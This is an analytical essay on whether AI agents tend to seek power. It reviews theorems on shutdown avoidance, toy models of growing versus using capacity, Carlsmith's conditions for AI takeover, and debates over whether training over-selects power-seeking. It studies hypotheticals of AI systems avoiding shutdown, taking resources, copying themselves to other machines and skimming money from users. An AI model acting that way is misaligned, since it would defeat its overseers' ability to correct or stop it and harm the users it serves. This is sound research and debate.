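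Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can train an agent for many tasks. This is plausible, but being able to redirect an agent in many ways does not make each way equally likely.

Turner and Tadepalli's analysis also shows that the same counting method can give opposite predictions, depending on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose that in the opening scene of the game, climbing down is the only one of five actions that avoids death. If rewards attach to the actions themselves, most reward functions favor dying, because four of the five actions are fatal. Most favor living if rewards attach to where the agent ends up, since surviving leaves many more outcomes open. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents whose rewards attach to actions as less worrying and also less useful.

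### Agents that have learned a goal

Neither of these papers deals with the objection that training does not pick goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses it by considering only the "training-compatible goal set", which is all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in the training states was optimal.

In CoinRun, for example, a player runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, then "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

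Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get back from there to any state it saw in training. Training therefore puts no limits on the rewards for the states ahead, so a goal that is compatible with training stays compatible when those rewards are rearranged. If there are *n* states ahead that the agent can keep returning to, and it cares enough about the future, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least 3/4.

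The true share may be much higher, because in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If γ is 0.9, an agent that can move straight to a lasting state and stay there collects the equivalent of ten times that state's reward, so shutdown is the better choice only if its reward is more than ten times as large.

This result needs more assumptions than the earlier ones:

- The agent learns a goal, and that goal is equivalent to a reward function.
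- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- None of the training states is reachable from the new one.

The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that loses a point for every step it runs would have good reason to shut down. The last assumption matters most for developers. If they train the agent on shutdown requests, and those situations share states with later ones, the rewards for those states can no longer vary freely and the proof no longer applies. The result is therefore strongest for systems facing situations very unlike their training.

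### Thorstad's three objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts the 2021 theorems as mathematics but argues that they do not support the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity.

He calls his first objection premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which becomes important to that argument once an agent is already trying to disempower humanity and people want to stop it. An agent can also seek POWER in Turner's sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

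This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophe, but the theorems still have a narrower use. The result about shutdown does not depend on the agent having a dangerous goal. If it held for real systems, it would matter because people rely on being able to switch off a faulty system, even one with no interest in controlling anybody.

Thorstad's second objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the room example, suppose that Dreamland has nine states, in which the agent only counts sheep in slightly different ways. There are now twelve lasting states, including the nine in Dreamland. As discounting vanishes, the agent enters Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, by the same calculation that had it avoiding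 shutdown in three cases out of four.

A defender of the theorems can accept this result, but that would imply that designers could solve the problem by adding harmless states. The defender can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but says that making it means abandoning the counting that produced the original result.

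The second reply can be made more precise. The figure of nine in twelve assumes that the agent's rewards for the nine states vary independently. But an agent that cares about delivering letters, for instance, has no reason to prefer one way of counting sheep to another. If the agent gives all nine states the same reward, Dreamland counts as one outcome and has the highest reward only one time in four, just as shutdown did.

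But the same agent might be indifferent between the three states beyond the room if none of them involves letters. Anyone who uses the count has to explain which outcomes a realistic goal would distinguish. Many goals concern the outside world, where a running agent can bring about many different results. This is some reason to think that shutdown rules out more than Dreamland offers, but it comes from a view about what goals are like and not from the theorems.

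Thorstad's third objection is that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have after a rearrangement. In his example, he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he came close to having those values. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements favor a crime, but the longer list of possible crimes does not make him more likely to commit one.

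One answer is that rearrangements represent an observer's ignorance, as they do for Tarsney, instead of the agent's psychology. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help with systems whose training the observer knows well.

Krakovna and Kramar give a better answer by rearranging only the rewards that training has not determined. Thorstad's upbringing settled how he feels about robbing old ladies, so their approach holds those values fixed. But his upbringing may not have settled how he would behave in circumstances unlike any he has known. The remaining weakness is the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. People and trained systems both carry some habits and values into new situations, and training on many examples of acceptable behavior could make some of these goals far more likely than others.

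### Turner's later reservations

Alexander Turner, who was lead author on the 2021 and 2022 papers, has become one of the sharper critics of how people use them. His main point is that a trained system does not necessarily try to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a note that reward changes a network during training, and so affects how it behaves later, but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. The question is then whether training produces an agent with the kind of goal the theorems describe.

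In an online exchange with Krakovna about the 2023 result, Turner went further, arguing that its central assumption was already known to describe some trained systems poorly. His example was a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Countless reward functions fit that training, including one that rewards only reaching the bottom-left square in mazes the network has never seen. Most of them would not lead the mouse to the corner or reliably to the cheese. In new mazes, the network tended to steer the mouse to the top right, and steered it more strongly toward cheese once it was there. Turner had predicted this by considering which habits training had reinforced. If the network's goal had been drawn at random from those compatible with its training, this behavior would have been very unlikely.

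Krakovna replied that one can use the compatible set to predict power-seeking without predicting everything an agent will do, because seeking power would help with many of the goals the agent might have learned. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are likely to be true. Both positions are reasonable, and they leave the result conditional. It applies to a trained system only to the extent that someone can show that the system learned a suitable goal and that training did not settle how it responds to shutdown.

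*The Veto Variable*, which relies on the theorems, also leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as having negative value. It restricts its claim to settings where researchers can prove or measure power-seeking.

Turner has said he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on this work and sometimes imagines retracting one or both papers, though he has called the first one well written within its scope. He thinks the 2022 paper is more likely to apply to realistic agents because it does not require optimal policies. He also thinks the theorems are informative about decision-makers that choose according to the outcomes they expect, such as how many diamonds a decision will produce. He still expects instrumental convergence in AI systems that pursue goals, but he does not think these theorems show that training will produce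 it.

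## Working out when gaining power pays and when using it pays

The theorems are about how many goals favor gaining power, but an agent with one particular goal has to decide how long to keep gaining power before using it. To show that an agent overused power-seeking, one must first work out when it should have stopped.

### A model with two choices

Suppose an agent has to translate as many books as it can before a deadline. It starts with one unit of computing capacity. In each period it does one of two things:

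- Grow: it spends the whole period increasing its capacity by a fraction r, and translates nothing.
- Use: it translates one book for each unit of capacity, and keeps the capacity.

Let n be the number of periods left, including the current one. An agent that uses its single unit throughout translates n books. An agent that grows once and then uses what it has translates (1 + r)(n − 1) books. Growing once more therefore pays only if

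(1 + r)(n − 1) > n, which simplifies to n > 1 + 1/r.

An agent that grows gives up one book now and gets r extra books in each of the n − 1 periods that follow, so growing is worthwhile only if those gains add up to more than one book. An agent with more capacity gives up and gains proportionally more, so the rule does not depend on how much power the agent already has. The agent should do all its growing first, because capacity added early helps in every later period.

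With ten periods and r = 0.5, the threshold is three periods. The agent should grow for seven periods, reaching about 17 units of capacity, and then translate for three. It finishes about 51 books, compared with 10 if it had translated from the start. Growing for eight periods and translating for two also gives about 51 books, because growing and translating are equally good when exactly three periods are left.

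If the agent grows for nine periods, it translates 38 books in the last one. This is overuse because a better plan was available. Someone who compared the plan only with immediate use would miss this, because 38 books is nearly four times what immediate use would have given. If the agent grows for all ten periods, it ends with about 58 units of capacity, the most it could have, but has translated no books.

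The best plan depends on the circumstances. If r were only 0.1, the threshold would be eleven periods, and the agent should start translating at once. If r were 0.5 but the supply of machines ran out at 3 units, the agent should grow for three periods and translate for seven. If translating used up the capacity, the agent could translate only once, so it should grow for nine periods and use all its capacity in the tenth, which is the same plan that counted as overuse earlier.

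Without a deadline, the model can have no best plan. Suppose the agent values a book translated one period later at 0.9 of a book translated now. With r = 0.5, growing for one more period multiplies the value of all its later work by 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, however long it has already been growing. Waiting another period therefore always looks better than starting, but an agent that always waits never translates anything. Real growth usually ends for some other reason, such as a limited supply or the danger of losing what one has.

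### When growing can fail

Gaining power is often risky. A rival may fight back, or an operator may notice the new machines and shut the agent down. Suppose that each period of growth carries a chance p of losing everything. Growing once more then raises the agent's average output only if

(1 − p)(1 + r)(n − 1) > n.

With r = 0.5 and p = 0.2, capacity grows on average by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The agent should therefore plan as if r were 0.2, which gives a threshold of six periods. In a ten-period job, it should grow for four periods instead of seven.

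| Periods spent growing | Books with no risk | Average books if p = 0.2 | Average books if p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 12.4 | 5 |
| 7 | 51.3 | 10.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 8.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 38.4 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 1/3, the average growth factor is 1, so trying to grow power gains nothing on average, and using it immediately is best no matter how far away the deadline is. In a ten-period job, using power immediately is already best once p reaches about 26%.

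The averages don't show how large a risk the agent is taking. If it grows for four periods with p = 0.2, it has a 41% chance of translating 30 books and a 59% chance of translating none. On average, that is 2.4 more books than the 10 it could have translated for certain. An agent with even a moderate dislike of risk would start translating straight away, so whether growing first is overuse depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

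### The right plan in the wrong task

Suppose an agent has learned to grow for seven periods, which is the best plan for a risk-free ten-period job, and someone gives it a four-period job. It grows for all four periods and reaches five times its starting capacity, but has no time left to translate any books. It could have translated 4 books by starting at once, or 4.5 by growing for one period first.

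An agent with a different rule, "grow until three periods remain", would have translated the 4.5 books. The two agents behave identically in ten-period jobs, so we can tell which rule each has learned only by watching them do a job of another length. In a twenty-period job, the agent that grows for seven periods would translate about 222 books when it could have translated nearly 3,000. Its fixed habit therefore makes it seek too much power in short jobs and far too little in long ones.

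Whether growing counts as overuse also depends on what the agent knew. Suppose it can't tell whether a job will last four periods or ten, and the two are equally likely. Growing for seven periods produces no books half the time and 51 the other half, for an average of about 26, and no other plan has a higher average. An agent that grows through a four-period job on those odds has made a reasonable bet and lost. If someone had told it that the job would last four periods, and it had understood, the same behavior would be overuse.

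### The turnpike in economics

Economists have long studied a similar trade-off, because a country that puts everything into building factories has nothing left to consume. In 1928, Frank Ramsey analyzed mathematically how much a nation should save. Turnpike theory, a later line of work that goes back to John von Neumann in 1945, considers a planner who wants to move an economy from one level of capital to another by a certain date. If the date is far enough away, the planner does best to move quickly to the path that would be ideal with no end date, stay close to it for most of the time, and leave it only near the end. The theory is named after fast toll roads, which can be the quickest route between distant towns even when they are indirect, but don't help on a short trip to the next village.

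In the translation model, growth is the turnpike. With r = 0.5, the agent leaves it when three periods remain, whether the job lasts ten periods or a hundred. It should therefore spend 70% of a ten-period job gaining power, and 97% of a hundred-period job. An observer of the first 97 periods of the longer job would see only power-seeking, though all of it would serve the agent's goal. The share of time an agent spends gaining power is therefore poor evidence of overuse unless one also knows how much time remains.

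The comparison is loose because, in the standard economic models, people consume something in every period and extra capital adds less and less as it accumulates. The ideal path in those models can therefore level off, whereas the translation agent's capacity grows at the same rate until it stops growing.

### Resources that pay for themselves

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked the related question of when an agent will take resources from a part of the world it does not care about. Their model divides the universe into separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and each action may require, consume or produce resources. The agent picks the plan that leads to the final state it values most.

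The central concept is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources than before and at some point gives it more. It may require resources at the start, as when building solar panels takes energy that the panels later return. A "free lunch" doesn't require any resources at the start.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares first consider an agent that does not care about a region. They prove that if a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves unused, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region. Other best plans may not, since the extra resources might be useless. They then prove that every best plan takes something from the region if the resources gained there let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. This also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided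 that the improvement elsewhere is larger than anything at stake in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently spoiled. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and can give some regions more weight than others. Burning a bit spoils it but yields one unit of energy, enough to flip another bit. If the agent gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to work on, it burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If it does give the region weight, it turns the 0s into 1s or burns them. The agent doesn't leave the region alone in either case, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that humans live there.

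Their condition resembles the growth rule, because the agent takes resources when it would gain more than it uses up and the surplus is useful. But only the final state counts in their model, and the agent can always add more steps to its plan, so gathering resources never delays anything it values. The agent also knows exactly what each action will do, so it never risks losing what it has. These assumptions remove both considerations that stopped the translation agent from growing.

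Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence which did not care about humans would be unlikely to leave them alone, because it would do so only if stripping the biosphere took more resources than it provided. They estimate that each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. The agent could take this energy as well as the plentiful energy elsewhere in the universe, which is a good reason to doubt that abundance alone would keep people safe. However, the figures cover only the energy available, not the delay or the chance that people would resist successfully, so they are little help in predicting what an agent would do when those drawbacks are large.

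### Goals that can be finished

The translation agent always wants more books, but many real tasks have an end, and these can call for no power-seeking or a great deal, depending on how demanding they are. Suppose the agent has ten periods to translate a fixed number of books, extra books are worthless, and r = 0.5 and p = 0.2 as before. If it needs 10 books, it should start translating immediately, and it is certain to succeed. If it needs 12, it has to grow once and succeeds 80% of the time. If it needs 40, it has to grow six times and succeeds only 26% of the time. Six periods of growth is two more than the agent that wants as many books as possible would choose.

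An agent that has finished its task still has some doubt that it succeeded, which is why Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent went on checking. That doubt is a reason to seek more power only if the attempt is less likely to ruin the result than the result is to be wrong already. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it has met its goal, and an attempt to gain power has a chance p of ruining the result. Even if the checks are perfect, the agent's chance of success after the attempt is at most 1 − p, so the attempt is worthwhile only if p is below 0.1%.

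Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes the same point about an AI that takes over the world to be sure it has made a single paperclip. If the takeover had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less attractive.

### Crawford's objection from cost

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, built a general objection on cases like these. He grants that an agent cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, but denies that every plan for fetching coffee must include security measures. In his view, a harmless goal leads to dangerous power-seeking only under extreme pressure to optimise, as in the paperclip case. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. It builds fortresses around the button, and it can always make an almost certain plan slightly more certain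 by using up another star.

Crawford replies that using up a star to gain a fraction of a percent would be a terrible return on investment. People have no economic reason to build a system that behaves like this, and good reason to build systems that weigh costs against benefits. Even the owners of a real paperclip factory would be trying to make a profit, and would not want to flood the market.

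Crawford also reinterprets an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Over millions of games, the hiding team learned to lock away ramps that the other team could have used to climb over walls. Carlsmith had cited this as evidence that AI systems discover the value of controlling resources. Crawford points out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them. This fits the growth rule well, since the hiders gained control of objects only once doing so was useful. But Crawford acknowledges that a more intelligent agent might have foreseen the threat and taken the ramps much earlier.

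The best reply to Crawford is that a return on investment has to be measured in something the agent values. Using up a star seems wasteful to people because they can think of better uses for it. An agent that values only the button has no better use for the star, so by its own standard it loses nothing by using it up. Crawford is describing the systems companies would like to have. Whether companies get such systems depends on whether training produces systems that care about the same losses their owners do.

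Adding costs to a system's goal would help, but it is harder than it sounds. A limit on net spending does not restrain an agent that can earn more than it spends. An agent that prefers to avoid effort might also start a second agent without this preference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that an agent which accepts any good enough plan could choose to build a powerful agent that pursues the goal without restraint. Crawford dismisses the possibility of starting a second agent as speculation piled on speculation, but starting another program is an ordinary action for software, so the possibility does not seem as remote as he suggests. He is still right that anyone who predicts power-seeking has to compare its costs and benefits for the agent in question.

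### Carlsmith's conditions

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) has the most detailed framework for that comparison. It lists what has to be true before an AI would "go rogue", by which Carlsmith means seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. This is close to what "overreach" means here. The paper groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

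The agency conditions concern planning. The AI has to be able to make plans and choose among them, and its planning has to drive its behavior. A language model might write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words for their effects on the world. The AI also has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it has to consider a plan for going rogue. Carlsmith is uneasy about relying on an AI not to consider one. If the AI would have liked a rogue plan but never thought of it, people would be safe only as long as a very intelligent system kept overlooking it.

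The motivation conditions are that the AI cares about some outcome in the world, and does so over a long enough time to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task with a ten-minute deadline. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. In the translation model, n would be too small. He thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful, though some are not, such as helping a company grow over five years. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example by learning to be "harmless" in a sense that included minimising harm in the distant future.

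Carlsmith regards AI systems that meet these conditions, or come close, as the default outcome of current development. He is much less sure about incentives. Here he compares the AI's best rogue plan with its best alternative, and asks how likely the rogue plan is to succeed and how the AI feels about four things:

- satisfaction: how good the alternative is
- ambition: how much it wants the power it would gain
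- inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.

He illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to leave the country and live under a false name. She would also have to lie and steal, and if she failed she might be caught.

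In an example with invented scores, she values her present life at 10 and the money, with life on the run, at 30. Her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of a successful theft by 5, to 25, and a failed attempt is worth −20. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 2.5 on average, so she stays in her job. She would attempt the theft only if the chance of success were above two thirds. If the company treated her better and her present life were worth 16, the chance would have to be above 80%. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowered the value by 25 instead of 5, even a successful theft would be worth less than her present life, so she would stay at any odds.

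The company can therefore try to change what she wants or what she is able to do. For AI, Carlsmith calls these approaches motivation control and option control, and he thinks most good behavior in everyday life depends on both. For example, parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and shops lock their doors. Neither approach has to be perfect if together they make honesty the better choice.

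### Why easy takeover changes the calculation

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI catastrophe avoids most of this comparison by assuming a superintelligent AI that can take over the world very easily and by many routes. The ease of takeover and the number of routes are separate assumptions that remove different obstacles.

If takeover is almost certain to succeed, the AI doesn't need to worry about failure. In the theft example, a 99% chance of success makes the average value of the attempt about 24.6, far above the 10 that the employee gets from her present life. If there are also many routes to takeover, the AI can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. An AI with a firm rule against lying, for example, might find a plan that does not count as lying by its own definition. Once both obstacles are gone, the AI only has to value the result slightly more than the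 best alternative, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to make takeover worth attempting.

The growth rule gives a similar result. If one period of growth multiplied the agent's capacity by 100 at no risk, the threshold would fall to 1.01 periods, so growing would be worthwhile whenever at least two periods remained. Tarsney's argument that near-absolute power would attract almost any agent also concerns this extreme case.

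Even this case has gaps. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that whether an agent wants to take over depends on the kind of takeover available to it. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but not if the only way to get it was to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. An agent may also have other goals that conflict with takeover. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world to check the paperclip would mean a month away from home, so they are better off making the paperclip and accepting a little doubt about it. Each reply that a powerful enough AI could take over without giving up anything else it wanted assumes an even more powerful AI.

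A commenter on that essay added that the alternative to takeover might itself be a way of gaining power. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its work, save its earnings and buy an enormous number of them. War is wasteful and can be lost, so trade could be the better deal even if takeover were easy. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, however, the agent trades with people only while it cannot get more by force. The two arguments are compatible, but they differ over how much an AI would lose by fighting, which depends on its strength relative to everyone who would oppose it, including other AI systems.

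Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone if progress is very fast, but he does not think it obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help restrain it. He thinks it is harder to avoid situations in which several AI systems together could disempower people. If a system might fail to take over, or has only a few routes to power, whether seeking power is worthwhile for it depends on the details of what it wants and what it can do.

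Carlsmith's framework applies to AI systems for which seeking power makes sense by their own standards. He deliberately leaves out intrinsic power-seeking. He calls it a real possibility, but says that assessing it requires specific claims about how AI systems acquire their motivations. Assessing overuse requires such claims too, because an agent that keeps growing through a four-period job is not responding to its incentives.

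## Judging the argument that training over-selects power-seeking

An agent that keeps gaining power during a task too short for that power to be useful most likely learned the habit in training. Suppose that gaining power works in most training tasks. A system that always seeks power will score well, and learning when not to will raise its score only a little. Training may then over-select power-seeking, meaning that the system learns to seek power more often than the payoff in each situation warrants.

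### What the exceptions are worth

The earlier example of the room and the shutdown state shows how small the extra score can be. Suppose that the agent faces many such tasks, each with new random rewards for shutdown and for the three states beyond the room. As discounting vanishes, three policies earn the following on average:

- Never entering the room earns 0.50, the average reward for shutdown.
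- Always entering, then picking the best of the three states, earns 0.75.
- Choosing perfectly among all four states earns 0.80.

An agent that starts out never entering gains 0.25 by learning the rule "always enter". Learning the exceptions adds only 0.05.

Shutdown is best in a quarter of the tasks, but learning these exceptions adds little because getting them wrong loses less. Entering the room when shutdown is best loses 0.2 on average, compared with 0.4 for shutting down when the room is best. With nine lasting states beyond the room instead of three, shutdown is best in only one task in ten. Learning the exceptions then adds less than 0.01, while the rule of entering the room adds 0.40. An agent therefore gains less from learning the exceptions when power is useful more often.

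An agent that can't see any of the rewards before it chooses has even less reason to make exceptions. If it enters the room with probability q, it earns 0.50 + 0.25q on average, so it does best to enter in every task, even though entering is right in only 75% of them. This becomes overuse only if the agent later sees the rewards and keeps entering regardless of them.

The example simplifies training to a choice between three finished policies. A real learning algorithm makes many small adjustments, and a loss of 0.05 is still a reason to adjust, so longer training might remove the error. The agent may also find a simple partial solution. If it looks only at the shutdown reward, and shuts down whenever that reward is above 0.75, it earns about 0.78 on average, which is more than half of the available improvement.

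Entering the room also carries no penalty in this example, and no mistake loses much reward. Suppose that entering carried a penalty of 20 in one task in a hundred. Always entering would then earn about 0.55 instead of 0.75, and staying out in those tasks would add four times as much reward as handling all the other exceptions correctly. Finally, the example doesn't cover the agent's motives or what it would do in tasks unlike those it trained on.

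### When training can stop at the wrong rule

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They consider a true goal and a proxy goal that call for the same behavior in most training situations but not all. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the exceptions make up a share α of training, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly scores at most α below the best average. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy policy, which may then do badly wherever exceptions are common.

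The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely, because many other policies are also within ε of the best. In the room example, the exceptions are common, but getting them wrong lowers the score only slightly, so training can stop at "always enter" if any score within 0.05 of the best is acceptable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In one set of mazes, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Agents trained in the standard way learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was similar in a harder task with keys and chests. But when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, exceptions in 1% of mazes were enough for agents to learn to go to the cheese. Because the threshold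 differed tenfold between two such similar tasks, nobody can infer from these results how many exceptions a system would need in order to learn when power is not worth having.

They propose choosing training situations by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score in that situation. For an agent that always enters the room, regret is highest when shutdown is worth 1 and all three room states are worth 0. A trainer looking for high regret would keep setting that task until the agent learned to shut down. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the best result by this standard is within ε of the best score in any mix of situations.

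In the corner mazes, every regret-based method tested worked when exceptions made up 1% of the training mazes. The methods could not help when training contained no exceptions, unless the trainer could create some. They also need a reward that is correct in the exceptions. For power-seeking, this means developers must already be able to tell how much power is too much.

### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

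So far, over-selection has been a matter of habit, but training might also make a system value power for its own sake. Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, argues for this in six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviors that complete tasks reliably, and those behaviors will carry over to new tasks.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
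4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The circuits that training strengthens, meaning the parts of the network behind those actions, will probably give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In the version that TurnTrout posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the wording in the sixth step and the conclusion is only "a decent chance".

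Turner illustrates the argument with an invented AI that tends to reserve more computing power than its experiments need, "just in case". It also negotiates too aggressively, and when it makes money online for its user, it moves a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the theft, each decision could be an innocent mistake, and the tendency would be wasteful but not dangerous. In a stronger form, the AI copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original, and tells itself that this is the best way to serve the user. Turner says we would call this motivated reasoning in a person, and that such an AI might sincerely believe it was on its overseer's side.

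He compares the process to a possible origin of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their views. People train chatbots to give answers that raters approve of. Flattery wins approval in many tasks and is easy to stumble on, so training reinforces it. The comparison supports the claim that a means which often earns reward can become too common. But raters reward the flattery itself and may never notice that anything is wrong. An AI that hoards machines gets no direct reward for doing so, and if machines cost money, hoarding them lowers its score.

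The sixth step is the weakest. When training reinforces an action that gains power, it strengthens whatever produced that action, which could be a plan that needed the power for the task, a habit of gathering power at the start of any task, or a liking for power. Turner recognizes this difficulty when he discusses remedies. Developers can reward an AI for its results or for the way it works, but an AI that wants power for its own sake and one that wants it only to finish the task may take the same actions. He therefore favors feedback based on the network's internal activity.

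But the same point counts against his conclusion, because if both motives get the same feedback, the feedback gives no reason to expect the bad one. Something else would have to favor the bad motive, such as its being simpler for the network to represent or appearing earlier in training.

An AI could also want too much power without wanting it for itself. Suppose an AI gathers machines for users' projects and is rewarded when the projects have them. If it overlearns this behavior, it would most naturally give projects too many machines rather than keep a supply for itself. Turner's premises therefore support overuse better than they support self-interested power-seeking.

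### gwern's objection and Turner's reply

The writer gwern, commenting on TurnTrout's forum post, saw no difference between this risk and ordinary instrumental convergence. An agent that has to deal with all kinds of tasks and people, gwern argued, should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, even if it cannot say what it would use them for. Like insurance, the reserve usually turns out to be unnecessary but sometimes pays for itself, and an agent that gave up whenever its hardware failed would be useless. Gwern also pointed out that deliberation has to stop somewhere, so a circuit can seek power "intrinsically" and still serve a purpose, as a muscle does when it contracts on a signal.

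Turner made two predictions, which he admitted were vague. He expected agentic systems to be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and to seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan to gain it. gwern replied that both already seemed true and were what one would expect from any flexible, intelligent agent. This is a good objection to the predictions, because behavior that fits both explanations is not evidence that training over-selects power-seeking.

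Another reader sent gwern's remarks about circuits to Turner and posted a paraphrase of his answer. According to this paraphrase, Turner meant that the whole system wants power intrinsically, not that the circuits were small agents with their own desires. In this account, the circuits produce power-seeking for no further reason, rather than because some larger plan calls for it. gwern answered that he did not understand the reply, and the exchange ended there.

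The two views predict different behavior when a reserve is plainly useless. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by reserving a spare machine but saves 20 if the main machine fails. Where machines fail in 10% of jobs, the spare is worth 2 points on average, so the agent should reserve it. Where they fail in 1% of jobs, it is worth only 0.2. If half the jobs are of each kind, always reserving a spare gains an average of 0.1 points per job, so an agent that cannot tell the two kinds apart should always reserve one. gwern's defence fits this agent well, but not one that knows its machines are reliable, understands that a spare is therefore not worth reserving, and reserves one anyway.

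A third commenter compared this possibility to having only a hammer. In this version, seeking power succeeds so often that the AI leans toward it even when it should be using the power it has. This goes beyond instrumental convergence but doesn't require the AI to want power for its own sake.

The numbers also suggest that training would correct the habit when learning the exceptions is worth more than learning the rule. Always reserving a spare machine gains 0.1 points per job, while reserving one only for the unreliable machines gains 0.5. The exceptions therefore add 0.4 points, four times as much as the rule. In the room example the rule was worth more than the exceptions. The difference is that reserving a spare machine carries a penalty in every job.

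### Why a habit might become a broad goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a more general reason to expect a system to learn goals of this kind. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that, all else equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to how humans evolved to want social approval, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

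They also expect some learned goals to be broad, applying to longer periods, larger scales or new kinds of task. For example, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, was trained to follow instructions in English, but it also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" may simply be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Similarly, "gather resources" may be easier to represent than "gather resources until three periods remain". If so, the system could lose the exception even if training included it.

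The rule of thumb also favors better goals. If developers train a system on thousands of different tasks, following instructions correlates with reward at least as consistently as gathering resources does, and probably more so. In the French example, the goal that spread was one the developers wanted. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann accept that a wider range of tasks would break many of the accidental links between resources and reward, and that a system could learn several goals, some good and some bad. Their argument makes it plausible that a system will acquire some tendency to seek resources, but it doesn't show that this tendency would override its other goals.

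### Amodei's objections

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and rejects the strong conclusion people draw from it. As he describes it, developers train a model in many environments with many goals, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model would "generalize the lesson" and acquire either an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about each task that predictably leads it to do so. It would then treat the real world as one more task and seek power there at humanity's expense.

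Amodei's general complaint is that proponents treat a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions as a proof. He says that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong. In his experience, predictions about what a model will carry over from millions of training environments have been especially unreliable.

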